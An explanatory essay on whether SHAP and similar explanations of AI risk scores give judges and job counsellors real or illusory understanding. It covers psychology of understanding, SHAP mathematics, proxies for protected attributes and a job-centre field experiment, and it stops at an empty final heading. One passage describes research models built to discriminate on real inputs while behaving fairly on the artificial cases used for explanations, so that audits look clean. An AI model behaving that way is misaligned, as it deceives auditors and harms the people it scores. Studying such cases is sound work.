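# Whether explanations of AI models give decision-makers warranted or unwarranted understanding

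## What it means to understand an AI model's decision

Courts, banks, hospitals and employers use AI models to estimate how likely an outcome is, such as a defendant missing a court date, a borrower defaulting or a patient getting worse. Many of these models are too complex for anyone to understand by inspecting them, so developers often attach an explanation, meaning information for people about why a model gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, already had a substantial explanation component (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*), and explainable AI has since become a research field of its own. An explanation may improve its readers' understanding, or it may only make them feel that they understand more.

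Suppose a judge has a few minutes to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Her screen shows a score from a risk assessment instrument, a tool that estimates risks such as rearrest or missing a court date. The score is high, and a single line below it reads "because of two missed court dates." This fits her experience, because she has seen many defendants fail to appear, so she feels she understands the score.

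### Models, features and explanations

A prediction model is a rule that turns facts about a case, called features, into an estimate. Here the features might include the defendant's age, the charge, employment, and the number of earlier missed court dates. Developers usually collect records of past defendants, including what each of them went on to do, and an algorithm adjusts the rule until its estimates fit those outcomes as well as possible. The features don't have to cause the outcome. Martens and colleagues point out that a model can predict accurately from proxies, which merely accompany a cause, without representing the causes at all.

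Explanations of a single output come in a few main kinds. Suppose that the average defendant in the records has a 20 percent chance of missing court, and that the model gives this defendant 40 percent. A feature attribution scores how much each feature contributed to that output. In this case, two missed dates add 15 points, being 22 years old adds 8, and a steady job subtracts 3. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, computes these contributions with a formula from cooperative game theory. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output, for instance that the score would have been medium with one missed date instead of two. A written explanation gives reasons in a sentence or a paragraph, which may come from a fixed template or from a language model. The line on the judge's screen is the largest entry of a feature attribution with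 "because" added in front.

An explanation can misdescribe the model. Often a separate algorithm produces the explanation, which may not match how the model works. Martens and colleagues describe a credit applicant who reads that "employment stability" counted against him, although the model does not use that feature. Faithfulness, which some papers call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output.

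### Three things the judge might understand

She might understand why defendants miss court. Some forget, some move and never get the notice, some cannot leave work, and some flee. After years as a judge, she has a mental model of this, meaning her own picture of which factors cause which outcomes. The line adds very little to that model, because two missed dates in a file show what happened but not why.

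She might instead understand how the model computes its score. The line helps with this if it is faithful, but it leaves out a good deal, including whether age also contributed, how much a second missed date adds to the first, and whether a date from ten years ago counts as much as one from last month. People easily mistake this question for the one about defendants. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", and add that even data scientists experienced in causal inference have trouble telling the two apart.

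Or she might understand when the score is wrong. Suppose this defendant missed both dates because he was in hospital. The model has no feature for hospital stays, so it counts both missed dates in full. To see that the score is too high, the judge has to know what the model lacks, and a list of what went into the score does not show that. She arguably needs this knowledge most, since she has to decide whether to follow the score. Researchers use the term "overreliance" to mean accepting a model's output when it is wrong.

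A person can easily have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. The engineer who built the model knows its formula but may never have met a defendant. A clerk who has compared scores with outcomes for ten years may know which scores to doubt without knowing the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) sets out a distinction by the philosopher John Greco that helps explain why a reader still confuses these kinds of understanding. Greco separates the thing a person understands from the representation through which she understands it. A driver who glances at the fuel gauge forms a belief about the fuel without thinking about the gauge. The judge reads her line the same way, as information about the defendant. But the line represents the model, the model represents the defendant, and either representation can be wrong.

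### Feeling, performance, confidence and trust

Felt understanding is how well a person believes she understands, and researchers measure it by asking her for a rating. Demonstrated understanding is how well she performs on a test, such as predicting the model's output for a new case (forward simulation). One reason to take performance seriously is the view, held by several philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a person who grasps how things connect can do something that others cannot. For example, mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the rest. Similarly, a judge who understood the model's decision could say what the score would have been if the defendant had missed one court date or had been forty years old.

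People's ratings of their own understanding can differ widely from their test performance, and the gap varies by subject. *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty* reports an international survey in which over 70 percent of participants said they could explain climate change, but 41 percent chose both the accepted definition and the accepted explanation, each from three options. Over 70 percent also said they could explain healthy nutrition, and at least 63 percent passed the test on it.

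Confidence in a decision is how sure the judge is that detaining this defendant is right, and it may rest entirely on the police report rather than the model's score. Trust is her willingness to rely on the model without checking each output. She can trust a model she knows nothing about, as most people trust a lift, or distrust one because she understands it well. So an experiment in which explanations raise trust or confidence does not by itself show that they improve understanding.

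Felt understanding is warranted when the content of the explanation supports it and demonstrated understanding matches it. If the judge thinks the line reveals why this defendant stays away from court, she feels that she understands more than the line supports. If she feels that she understands the model but cannot predict its next score, her felt understanding exceeds her demonstrated understanding. An explanation does not have to be complete to give warranted understanding. Causal explanations of a complex world always leave something out, as *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) argues about science, and Heck advises treating all of them as provisional. A judge who knows that the line names one contribution among several, and that it does not give the reasons for the missed dates, may understand only a little, but she judges accurately how much she understands.

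A true belief that she reached by luck does not count as understanding. The software might print the same line for every defendant with a missed date on file, regardless of what affected the score. If missed dates did affect this defendant's score, her belief about the model is true, but she would have believed the same thing if only age had affected it. Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, describes a similar case in which someone sees several people swallow a substance and die, and concludes that the substance is lethal. It is lethal, but each of those deaths had another cause, such as a heart attack or an aneurysm. When one more person dies, this time from the substance, the observer names the right cause but, Grimm argues, still does not understand the death.

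Philosophers dispute whether a person who is right by luck can have understanding. Jonathan Kvanvig holds that an accurate grasp can count as understanding however lucky its origin, as long as it fits the person's evidence. The stricter view, that such luck rules out understanding, is more useful for someone who decides one defendant's case after another, because a lucky grasp of the model's decision about one defendant gives her nothing to go on with the next.

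### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on what they named the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overrate their grasp of how something works until they have to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items they then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Finally they rated their understanding again on the same scale.

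People rated their understanding higher before they tried to explain than afterwards. They also overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Boastfulness alone would not explain this difference, because it should have inflated all of these ratings equally.

A likely cause of the illusion of understanding is that people mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it works. Everyday language encourages this mistake. In an example from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone pairing a phone with a speaker asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Similarly, a judge who knows that a risk score flags defendants who may not return to court can mistake that knowledge for an understanding of how the score is computed.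 Another suspected cause is that people treat information they could easily look up as their own knowledge. For this reason, *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, predicts that the illusion will grow as search engines and AI systems supply answers more seamlessly.

The drop in ratings may mean that trying to explain something lowers people's opinion of their knowledge in general, whereas the usual account is that they discover a particular gap. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had people rate their knowledge of six items, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. Ratings fell even for items people hadn't been asked to explain. After trying to explain a zipper, for example, they reported knowing less about how snow forms. Meyers and colleagues also warn that second ratings on subjective scales are often lower even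 when nothing has happened in between. However, the effect of explaining also appeared in the two of their three experiments that included a comparison group that explained nothing.

Unlike these participants, the judge reads an explanation and never has to write one. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that learners are particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone else does the explaining. That is plausible, but the paper supports it by citing Rozenblit and Keil's work, in which the overestimate became apparent because people had to produce explanations themselves.

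### Whether the feeling is evidence

The philosopher J. D. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argued that a sense of understanding does not prove that one understands. People tend to accept an explanation when it feels right. On his account, that feeling is a kind of confidence that one has an accurate description of the causes, and two well-documented biases contribute to it.

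One bias is hindsight. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants in a study by Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth estimated the chances of various outcomes. When they later tried to recall their estimates, they remembered them as closer to the truth than they had been. After three to six months, 84 percent of participants showed this bias. People reading an explanation of a model's decision are in much the same position, because they already know the outcome. The other bias is overconfidence. In a second study, people judged which causes of death were most frequent and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 percent of the time, and when they gave odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right between 85 and 90 percent of the time.

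Trout concludes that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. The ancient physician Galen, for example, presumably had it when he wrongly traced melancholy to black bile. Trout also thinks the feeling does harm, because people stop looking for other causes once they have it.

His laboratory evidence concerns forecasts and questions of fact. He extends it to explanations because he sees no reason to expect them to be different, and Rozenblit and Keil's results support him, since people overrated their causal knowledge most. But the figures on odds also show that people who gave longer odds were right more often, so their confidence did carry some information, though far less than they supposed.

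Grimm replies to Trout on similar grounds, objecting that he dwells on spectacular failures. Ptolemy was wrong about the heavens, but he was presumably often right about why a fire would not catch or why a horse was limping. Grimm also cites experiments by Alison Gopnik and colleagues, in which children as young as two worked out which objects made a machine light up and play music. Adults did well when Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked them to infer which of three imaginary aliens was reading the others' minds, particularly when they could intervene and watch the effects. But both tasks were so strange that nobody brought prior beliefs to them. Grimm therefore calls the sense of having grasped a cause conditionally reliable, meaning that it is a good cue when a person has true background beliefs and plentiful, varied data, and handles the data with care.

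Other philosophers also disagree about the value of the feeling of understanding. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009), in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*, report that Peter Lipton regards the feeling as an incentive to seek understanding and plausibly a guide in the search, while Petri Ylikoski considers it harmful. Henk de Regt, who had earlier defended the notion of understanding against Trout, does not treat the feeling as evidence of understanding and looks at people's skills instead. According to *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, he and Trout both identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions.

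By Grimm's conditions, the judge's feeling of understanding is likely to be a better guide to defendants than to the model. She has watched defendants for years, so the feeling may be a fair guide to why they miss court, although she never finds out whether the people she detained would have come back. She has no comparable experience with the model. The explanation feels right to her because it agrees with what she believes about defendants, and it would feel just as right if missed court dates had hardly affected the score.

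## How a feature score comes to read as a cause

The words "because of two missed court dates" came from a SHAP score, which has an exact definition that concerns only the model's output.

### How SHAP calculates a score

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the winnings of a group among its members when each member's worth depends on who else has already joined. SHAP treats the features as the members and the model's output as the winnings. The score of feature i is

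$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all d features, S is any group of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of that group. v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, so the square bracket is the change in expected output when feature i is added. The fraction is a weight, and the exclamation marks are factorials (3! is 3 × 2 × 1). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, explains the weight as the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features are added in random order. A feature's score is therefore the average change in expected output when it is added, taken over all possible orders.

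Before any feature is known, the expected output is the model's average. Once all of them are known, it is the output for this case. Every order of arrival leads from the average to this output, so the scores always add up to the gap between them:

$$\phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_d = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

This is why the defendant's scores of 15, 8 and −3 add up to 20, the number of points by which his risk exceeds the average.

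Shapley proved that this is the only rule with all four of these properties: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal scores, a member who never changes anything gets zero, and the scores for two games played together are the sums of the scores for each. SHAP owes much of its authority to this proof. But the proof takes v as given, and for a prediction model somebody has to choose v. A model normally needs all its inputs, so the software has to fill in the "unknown" ones somehow.

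The calculation also takes a lot of computing, because d features form 2^d groups to evaluate. Above about 20 features, an exact answer is generally infeasible except for models built from decision trees. For other models, the software evaluates only a sample of the groups, and Martens and colleagues warn that two runs with different random seeds can produce different sets of important features.

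### One case, two sets of scores

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a model with two features to show how much depends on the filling-in. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal frequency, and the two features always match. Feature 1 might record that a defendant missed a court date, and feature 2 that the court issued a warrant for it, as this court always does. The model outputs the value of feature 1 and ignores feature 2, so its average output is 0.5. For a defendant with a 1 on both features, the output is 1, so the scores have to divide the difference of 0.5 between that output and the average.

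The interventional version of SHAP fills in an unknown feature with values from the whole population, whatever the known features are. The conditional version uses only values from people who match the case on the known features.

| Features known | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Feature 1 (missed date) | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 (warrant) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

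Two features can be added in two orders. In the interventional version, adding the missed date first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and adding the warrant then changes nothing. Adding the warrant first leaves the expected output at 0.5, because the software still draws the missed date from the whole population, and adding the missed date then raises it to 1. Each feature contributes the same amount in both orders, so the missed date scores 0.5 and the warrant scores 0.

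The warrant gets a higher score in the conditional version. Everyone with a warrant has missed a date, so learning of the warrant raises the expected output to 1, and learning of the missed date afterward adds nothing. Each feature adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so each gets a score of 0.25.

Both calculations are correct. The interventional scores measure how the output depends on what a clerk types into each field while the other fields vary as usual. The conditional scores measure how much each fact helps an observer predict the model's output. Knowing what is in the warrant field helps a lot in predicting the output, even though altering that field does not change it.

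Janzing and colleagues argue that only the interventional version explains the model, because a feature the model ignores should get a score of zero. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, had instead defined it by the conditional version and used the interventional one as a convenient approximation. Janzing's team also tested both versions on linear models. They took the correct score to be the feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, and the interventional scores came closer. But the interventional version reduces to that formula in a linear model, so this result follows mostly from how the team defined the correct score.

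The interventional version has its own drawback. To find the expected output when only the missed date is known, the software runs the model on a defendant who missed a date but has no warrant, though no such person exists. This is harmless here because the model ignores warrants. But Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that it is not harmless in general, because a model has learned little about combinations that never occur in its training data, yet its outputs for them still affect the scores. They cite work by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial cases, so the explanations made the models look fair.

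### Three meanings of "because of age"

"High risk because of age" can mean at least three things:

- **The model:** the entry in the age field moved the model's score.
- **The records:** in the data, defendants of this age miss court more often.
- **The world:** being this age makes people miss court.

SHAP, at least in its interventional version, supports the claim that a feature caused the model's output. Janzing and colleagues need only one causal premise for this, that a program's inputs cause its output. They expressly leave open how the features affect one another outside the computer. Sarpong and Commey list the statement that a feature "caused the prediction" among misreadings from published papers, and think it requires strong assumptions about how the data arose. That seems too strict for a program that anyone can rerun with a different input.

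Still, a score is an average over many hypothetical cases, and it may not match what happens when one input changes. Suppose a model has two yes/no features whose four combinations are equally common. It outputs 1 if both are yes, 0 if only one is, and 3 if neither is, so its average output is 1. For a case with two yeses, each feature lowers the expected output by 0.5 if its value is revealed first and raises it by 0.5 if revealed second. Each score averages these two effects, so both scores are zero, even though changing either feature to no would lower the output from 1 to 0. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can give zero to features that matter for a prediction and credit to features that do not. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same criticism and notes that SHAP has kept growing in popularity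 regardless.

A feature can have a positive score even when increasing it would lower the output. Kumar and colleagues give the example of the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0. A person at x = 1 gets the highest possible output and a score of +2 for x. She might take this score as a reason to increase x, but doing so would lower her output.

Feature-scoring methods can agree with one another and still describe the model poorly. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) ranked features inside a language model with SHAP and two other methods, then altered those features and measured the effect. The three rankings resembled one another but matched the measured effects poorly. The experiment covered only one task and one layer of one model.

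A score alone doesn't support the claim about the records. In the two-feature example, warrants are perfectly correlated with missed dates but get an interventional score of zero. A feature unrelated to the outcome can also get a nonzero score. Suppose a court's files count some clerical errors as missed dates, and the model subtracts an estimate of those errors to correct the count. The errors have nothing to do with who turns up in court, yet they get a negative score, as if they made defendants more reliable. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that its negative score looks the same as that of a feature that really lowers the outcome. Conditional scores come closer to describing the records because they reflect how features occur together, but they still average the model's output, which may differ from what defendants did.

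A feature score is even further from establishing a claim about the world. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from the health survey records of about 25,500 people. Higher blood pressure lowered the model's predicted risk. This is a correct description of the model, but it would be alarming as medical advice.

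### When a score does reflect a cause

SHAP's own documentation contains a clear demonstration of the gap between what a model relies on and what causes an outcome. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, so they knew the true effect of every feature.

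SHAP showed that bug reports raised the model's prediction of renewal. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and running into bugs made people slightly less likely to renew. Customers who needed the product used it more, so they ran into and reported more bugs, but they renewed anyway. The model had no feature for need. Larger discounts lowered the prediction even though they made renewal more likely, because sales staff offered them to customers who seemed ready to leave. Advertising was among the three most important features but had no effect on renewal. It was correlated with heavy use and recent upgrades, which did affect renewal.

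SHAP correctly showed the effect of one feature, the strength of the economy, which raised both the predicted and the true chance of renewal. Dillon and colleagues explain that the economy varied independently of the other features and of anything unmeasured, so its score did not reflect the effects of other factors. They add that such independence is uncommon outside experiments. In a court file, for example, age is hardly independent of other features, since older defendants have had more time to acquire a record, a job and a settled address.

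Without independence, an analyst needs a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. Dillon and colleagues had measured everything that influenced both advertising spending and renewal, so they could remove those influences statistically, and they correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewal. They could not do the same for bug reports because they had not measured need.

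Sarpong and Commey credit Janzing and colleagues with showing that attributions can have a causal interpretation if the causal graph is correct and the model approximates the true averages well. That goes beyond what Janzing's team wrote, since they made no claims about causes outside the computer. Other researchers build the graph into the calculation. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) replaces the usual way of filling in unknown features with one that follows the graph's arrows. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) gives an example of why the direction of the arrows matters. Learning that someone has a degree changes our estimate of their age, so conditional SHAP passes some influence from degree to age, even though getting a degree doesn't affect a person's age.

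When the causal graph is unknown, *Causal SHAP* (2025) infers one from the data using statistical tests. *FADO* (2026) trains a neural network on artificial tables with known causes to estimate how the outcome would change if someone altered each feature. Both can go wrong when the data do not reveal the true causal structure. A court that wants to know whether youth leads people to miss hearings would have to defend a theory of why people miss hearings, and its answer would depend on that theory as much as on the score.

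Some evidence also suggests that ordinary scores can help to find causes. Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Both versions of SHAP ranked the 40 higher than chance would, and the conditional version did better. This was a favourable case, because the simulated response depended only on measured genes and random noise. The ranking was also meant to pick genes that a biologist could test in a laboratory before anyone relied on them, whereas a judge has to decide about the defendant that day.

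### How proxies hide a protected attribute

Shared credit matters most when one of the features is legally protected, such as ethnicity. Suppose that in one case membership of an ethnic group raises a risk score by 0.5 above the average and an unrelated criminal record raises it by 0.2, so the explanation ranks ethnicity first. Now suppose the data also contain postcode, school, first language and place of birth, and that each matches ethnicity perfectly. The conditional version credits the whole 0.5 to whichever of the five is added first, so each gets 0.1 when averaged over all orders. The criminal record now ranks first with 0.2, although the model gives every defendant the same score as before.

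The interventional version can hide ethnicity more completely. If the model uses only the postcode, the postcode gets 0.5 and ethnicity gets zero. Real proxies are imperfect and split the credit less evenly, but they shift the scores in the same direction.

Kumar and colleagues point out that if a sensitive feature has a perfect proxy, two auditors of effectively the same model can report different results because only one of them counts the proxy as a separate feature. In the example above, where ethnicity and the criminal record act separately, adding up the five scores recovers the 0.5. But Kumar and colleagues show that when features interact, the sum generally does not equal the score that the sensitive feature had on its own.

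Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, add that the proxies may be effects of the protected attribute. A person's ethnicity may have influenced where she lives and which school she attended, so the list can rank ethnicity below its own effects. Short explanations make this worse. The job counsellors in their field experiment saw only six of 95 features, so they would not see a protected attribute that had dropped to seventh place.

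Conditional scores can help an auditor find that a model depends indirectly on an attribute its developers removed. In the mortality study, Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of the model and then calculated its score anyway. The interventional score was zero, but the conditional score was not, because body mass index is correlated with waist size and the other features. Chen and colleagues concede that simpler checks of correlation would also reveal this kind of dependence. A score of zero for ethnicity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is interventional or conditional.

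### Why readers supply the cause

Even when a score is correct, readers have to work out much of its meaning themselves, starting with what the output is being compared to. SHAP scores explain why an output differs from the average output, and Kumar and colleagues object that the average may not correspond to any case. In the two-feature example, the average is 0.5, but the model outputs only 0 or 1. The judge is more likely to compare the defendant with others facing the same charge, or with the last person she released. Changing the comparison changes the scores. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Each input gets half the credit if the baseline is two zeros, but the second gets all of it if the first input is already 1 in the baseline and the second is 0.

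In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) offer an account of how readers fill such gaps. Drawing on research into how people explain one another's behaviour, they argue that we look for how the actor understood the situation, what in their surroundings led them to see it that way, what else affected the outcome, and what would have happened otherwise. In their example, a self-driving car hits a wall. Dirt on the camera made the software misread a 20 km/h sign as 50, so the car drove too fast, and then a hidden bump threw it off the road. A reader of this explanation knows that cleaning the camera would have prevented the misreading, and that removing the bump would have prevented the crash but not the speeding.

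A feature attribution gives only part of a causal explanation. It shows which part of the input mattered, but not how the model interpreted it, and often not what the alternative was. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a program that rates the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive and highlights part of it as the reason. The reader can't tell whether replacing "Mexican" with "Indian" or "fish" would have changed the rating. She will probably assume an answer without noticing, and may learn that it was wrong only when the program later does something she didn't expect.

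People also tend to understand a machine by imagining what they would have thought in its place, and this is probably a large part of why they read a feature score as a cause. If a probation officer tells the judge that a man is high risk because he is 22, the officer means that young men are unreliable about court dates, and the judge can ask how the officer knows. When software displays the same words, the judge can easily read them as the view of someone who has thought about young men, although SHAP shows only that the 22 in the age field raised the model's output.

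Jacovi and colleagues analysed how a hypothetical reader might understand each kind of explanation, without testing real readers. Experiments on what readers infer, covered in a later section, support the general worry. Even data scientists who use SHAP often misunderstand its output. Kumar and colleagues also describe a company meeting, observed by other researchers, at which managers judged a new model useful because its most important features matched their business intuitions.

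### The defence that SHAP only describes the model

Much of this criticism is weaker if SHAP was only meant to describe a model. Its documentation defines a SHAP value as the impact of a feature's evidence on the model's output. Chen and colleagues, who include both of SHAP's inventors, recommend scores that are "true to the model" for most uses. Their example is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. Using real loan data, they replaced applicants' features with average values one at a time, in the order SHAP ranked them. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. The interventional ranking is useful to an applicant who needs the bank's approval, whether or not the changes would make her more likely to repay.

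The defence holds for the mathematics but is less convincing for the displays. SHAP's *waterfall plot*, the standard chart for a single prediction, starts from the average output and adds a red or blue bar for each feature until it reaches the output for this case. RDocumentation describes a similar chart in which features are "pushing the prediction higher". These descriptions mention the prediction, but on the chart the reader sees a fact about a person, such as an age or an income, next to a bar showing a push up or down.

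Chart labels can also fail to mention the model. The article by Dillon and colleagues was written to warn against causal readings, but the axis of its main charts is labelled "higher means more likely to renew". The axis shows the model's estimate of renewal, and the label is false if read as a description of how bug reports and advertising affect customers.

Sometimes an odd result puts the reader on guard. The waterfall documentation uses a model that predicts whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and for one man a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers the predicted chance. Hardly anyone would conclude that investment profits reduce people's income, and the documentation notes that finding the reason would take a closer look at the data. Readers have less reason to be suspicious when a score is plausible. Dillon and colleagues observe that nothing seems wrong with the idea that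 advertising increases renewals, so a company could easily have acted on it and learned of the mistake only after spending the money.

Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report ten things with any attribution, including the comparison point, how the method fills in unknown features, and its known ways of failing. They wrote the list for research papers and applied studies, and the judge's screen shows none of these things, not even the average used as the comparison point. SHAP's number supports the claim that the model added 15 points for two missed court dates, but the judge reads that the defendant is high risk because of them.

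## A field experiment on explanations that match or contradict beliefs

The judge accepts the line about missed court dates partly because it agrees with what she already believes about defendants. A field experiment at a European employment service gives evidence on how such agreement affects real decisions. Counsellors there rated how likely newly unemployed people were to stay out of work. Wan and colleagues (2022) analysed how an explanation that matched the counsellors' beliefs affected their confidence. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) used the same experiment to study an explanation that contradicted the counsellors' beliefs.

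### The experiment

People in this country must register at a job centre to receive unemployment benefits. A counsellor then rates their risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high, where long-term means involuntarily out of work for twelve months or more. Neither analysis names the country, but the counsellors' screens were in Portuguese, and *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) describes a system of this kind at Portugal's national employment agency. Counsellors there use the ratings when assigning people to retraining, CV help or job-search training, so if a rating is wrong, the help can go to the wrong person.

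From October 2019 to June 2020, the researchers ran a new prediction model in six job centres. It estimated each person's risk from 95 features, 89 of them about the person and six about the job centre. All the counsellors saw the model's rating and the underlying risk score. They also saw an older model's rating, as the service's rules required.

The researchers randomly chose three of the six centres, with 79 counsellors, to receive explanations along with the model's ratings. Counsellors there saw a list of six features picked by SHAP. A high rating came with the six features that had raised the person's risk most, a low rating with the six that had lowered it most, and a medium rating with three of each. The other three centres, with 77 counsellors, got no list. In all six centres, counsellors kept the model's rating or replaced it with their own, then stated their confidence in the final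 rating from 1 to 5.

### Why a familiar list might raise confidence

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Wan and colleagues expected it here because SHAP explanations list features that seem to be causes, which a counsellor can compare with the causes in her own mental model of unemployment. If she thinks that people over 56 struggle to find jobs, and "over 56" is on the list, she may take this as support for her belief and become more confident in the rating, although the list shows only that this feature raised the model's output.

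The comparison is easy to make because both lists are short. Tania Lombrozo found in 2007 that people prefer explanations with few causes, even when a more complicated explanation is somewhat more probable. Hongjing Lu and colleagues argued in 2008 that people learn about causes as if they expected only a few strong ones. Psychologists call such mental models sparse. SHAP scores all 95 features, but the software displays only the top six, which reduces a complicated calculation to roughly the form in which people already think.

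Wan and colleagues checked whether the counsellors thought this way by fitting statistical models that predicted ratings from the candidates' features, and counting the coefficients in each model. The model of an individual counsellor's ratings needed 62, the model of all counsellors' ratings together 121, and the model of the algorithm's own ratings 145. The order is as expected, but the test is weak. The six centres registered almost 45,000 people during the trial, fewer than 300 for each counsellor, and models fitted this way tend to keep fewer coefficients when there is less data. Also, 62 coefficients is far more than the handful of strong causes that the psychologists had in mind.

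Confirmation bias could make decisions unfair even if the predictions are sound. In an example from the 2022 analysis, a model predicts that two job applicants will perform equally well, and the explanation attributes the first applicant's prediction to a PhD and the second's to an online course certificate. An employer who believes in PhDs will feel more confident in the first applicant and hire them.

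### Working out what the counsellors believed

The researchers inferred the counsellors' beliefs from their final ratings rather than asking about them directly. They used LASSO regression, a method that estimates how strongly each feature is associated with an outcome and penalises the total size of the estimates, so that weak features drop out. They raised the penalty until seven features were left. The strongest by far was receiving a social integration subsidy, which was associated with high ratings. The others were age, being 36 to 45, being over 56, having lost a job because a contract ended, earlier suspensions of a subsidy, and an earlier spell of long-term unemployment. Wan and colleagues treated these seven as the strong causes in the counsellors' shared mental model. For each case, they then counted how many of the six features SHAP picked were among the seven.

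This count is a rough measure of agreement. Three of the seven features concern age, so an explanation that lists both "age" and "over 56" scores two matches for what is surely one belief. The count also ignores direction, so a feature matches even if it lowers the model's risk estimate and the counsellor thinks it raises the risk.

A more serious problem is that the counsellors saw the model's rating before giving their own. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their regression strictly describes the judgement of "algorithm + human", but they assume that this is close to the human part. There is reason to doubt that assumption, because the team ran a similar regression on the algorithm's ratings alone for the 2024 analysis, and the nine features it selected include five of the counsellors' seven supposed beliefs. Counsellors and algorithm may have learned the same facts about the job market.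 But if the counsellors often just kept the model's rating, the seven features partly describe the model, and a "match" means only that the explanation listed features the model usually relies on. An explanation that listed none of them would then indicate an unusual case, in which a counsellor might lose confidence whatever she believed.

### Where the difference in confidence came from

In the centres with explanations, the researchers subtracted the average confidence in cases with no matches from the average in cases with at least four. They did the same in the other centres, using the list that the software would have displayed there. They then subtracted the second difference from the first to remove any gap that exists only because some kinds of case are harder to judge. The result was 0.284 of a point on the five-point scale. Adding cases with one match to the no-match group lowered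 the result to 0.078, and adding cases with two matches as well lowered it to 0.028.

Wan and colleagues conclude that an explanation which overlaps with a counsellor's mental model increases her confidence relative to other cases. The word "relative" matters a good deal. Their regression results make it possible to work out the four averages behind the figure of 0.284:

| | Without explanation | With explanation | Effect of the explanation |
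|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more matches | 3.734 | 3.768 | +0.034 |
| No matches | 3.878 | 3.628 | −0.250 |

In this comparison, a matching explanation raised counsellors' confidence by an average of about 0.03 points, while an explanation with no match lowered it by 0.25 points. The drop accounts for almost nine-tenths of the difference between the two.

The wider comparisons give results in the same direction. All three comparisons use the same cases with four or more matches, which showed an increase of 0.034. The cases with fewer matches showed a drop of 0.250 with no matches, a drop of 0.044 with at most one, and a rise of 0.006 with at most two. The published standard errors imply that cases without any match were rare, perhaps one in 25 of those with two matches or fewer. The increase of 0.034 is a little over two standard errors from zero, which would just pass the usual test of significance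 if every case were independent evidence.

Without explanations, counsellors were most confident, at 3.878, in the cases with no match. Seeing six features she hadn't considered may have given a counsellor good reason to doubt her rating, or it may have lowered her confidence without good reason. Comparing confidence with the candidates' later outcomes could have shown which was true, but the 2022 analysis does not make that comparison.

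Its interpretation of the other centres is also hard to follow. Counsellors there were less confident in cases with many potential matches than in cases with none. Wan and colleagues suggest that they grew less certain because important features overlapped with their beliefs but no explanation was given. These counsellors never saw a list, so whether it would have matched their beliefs cannot have affected them. More likely, people who are over 56 or receive a social integration subsidy are harder to assess.

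### When counsellors overruled the model

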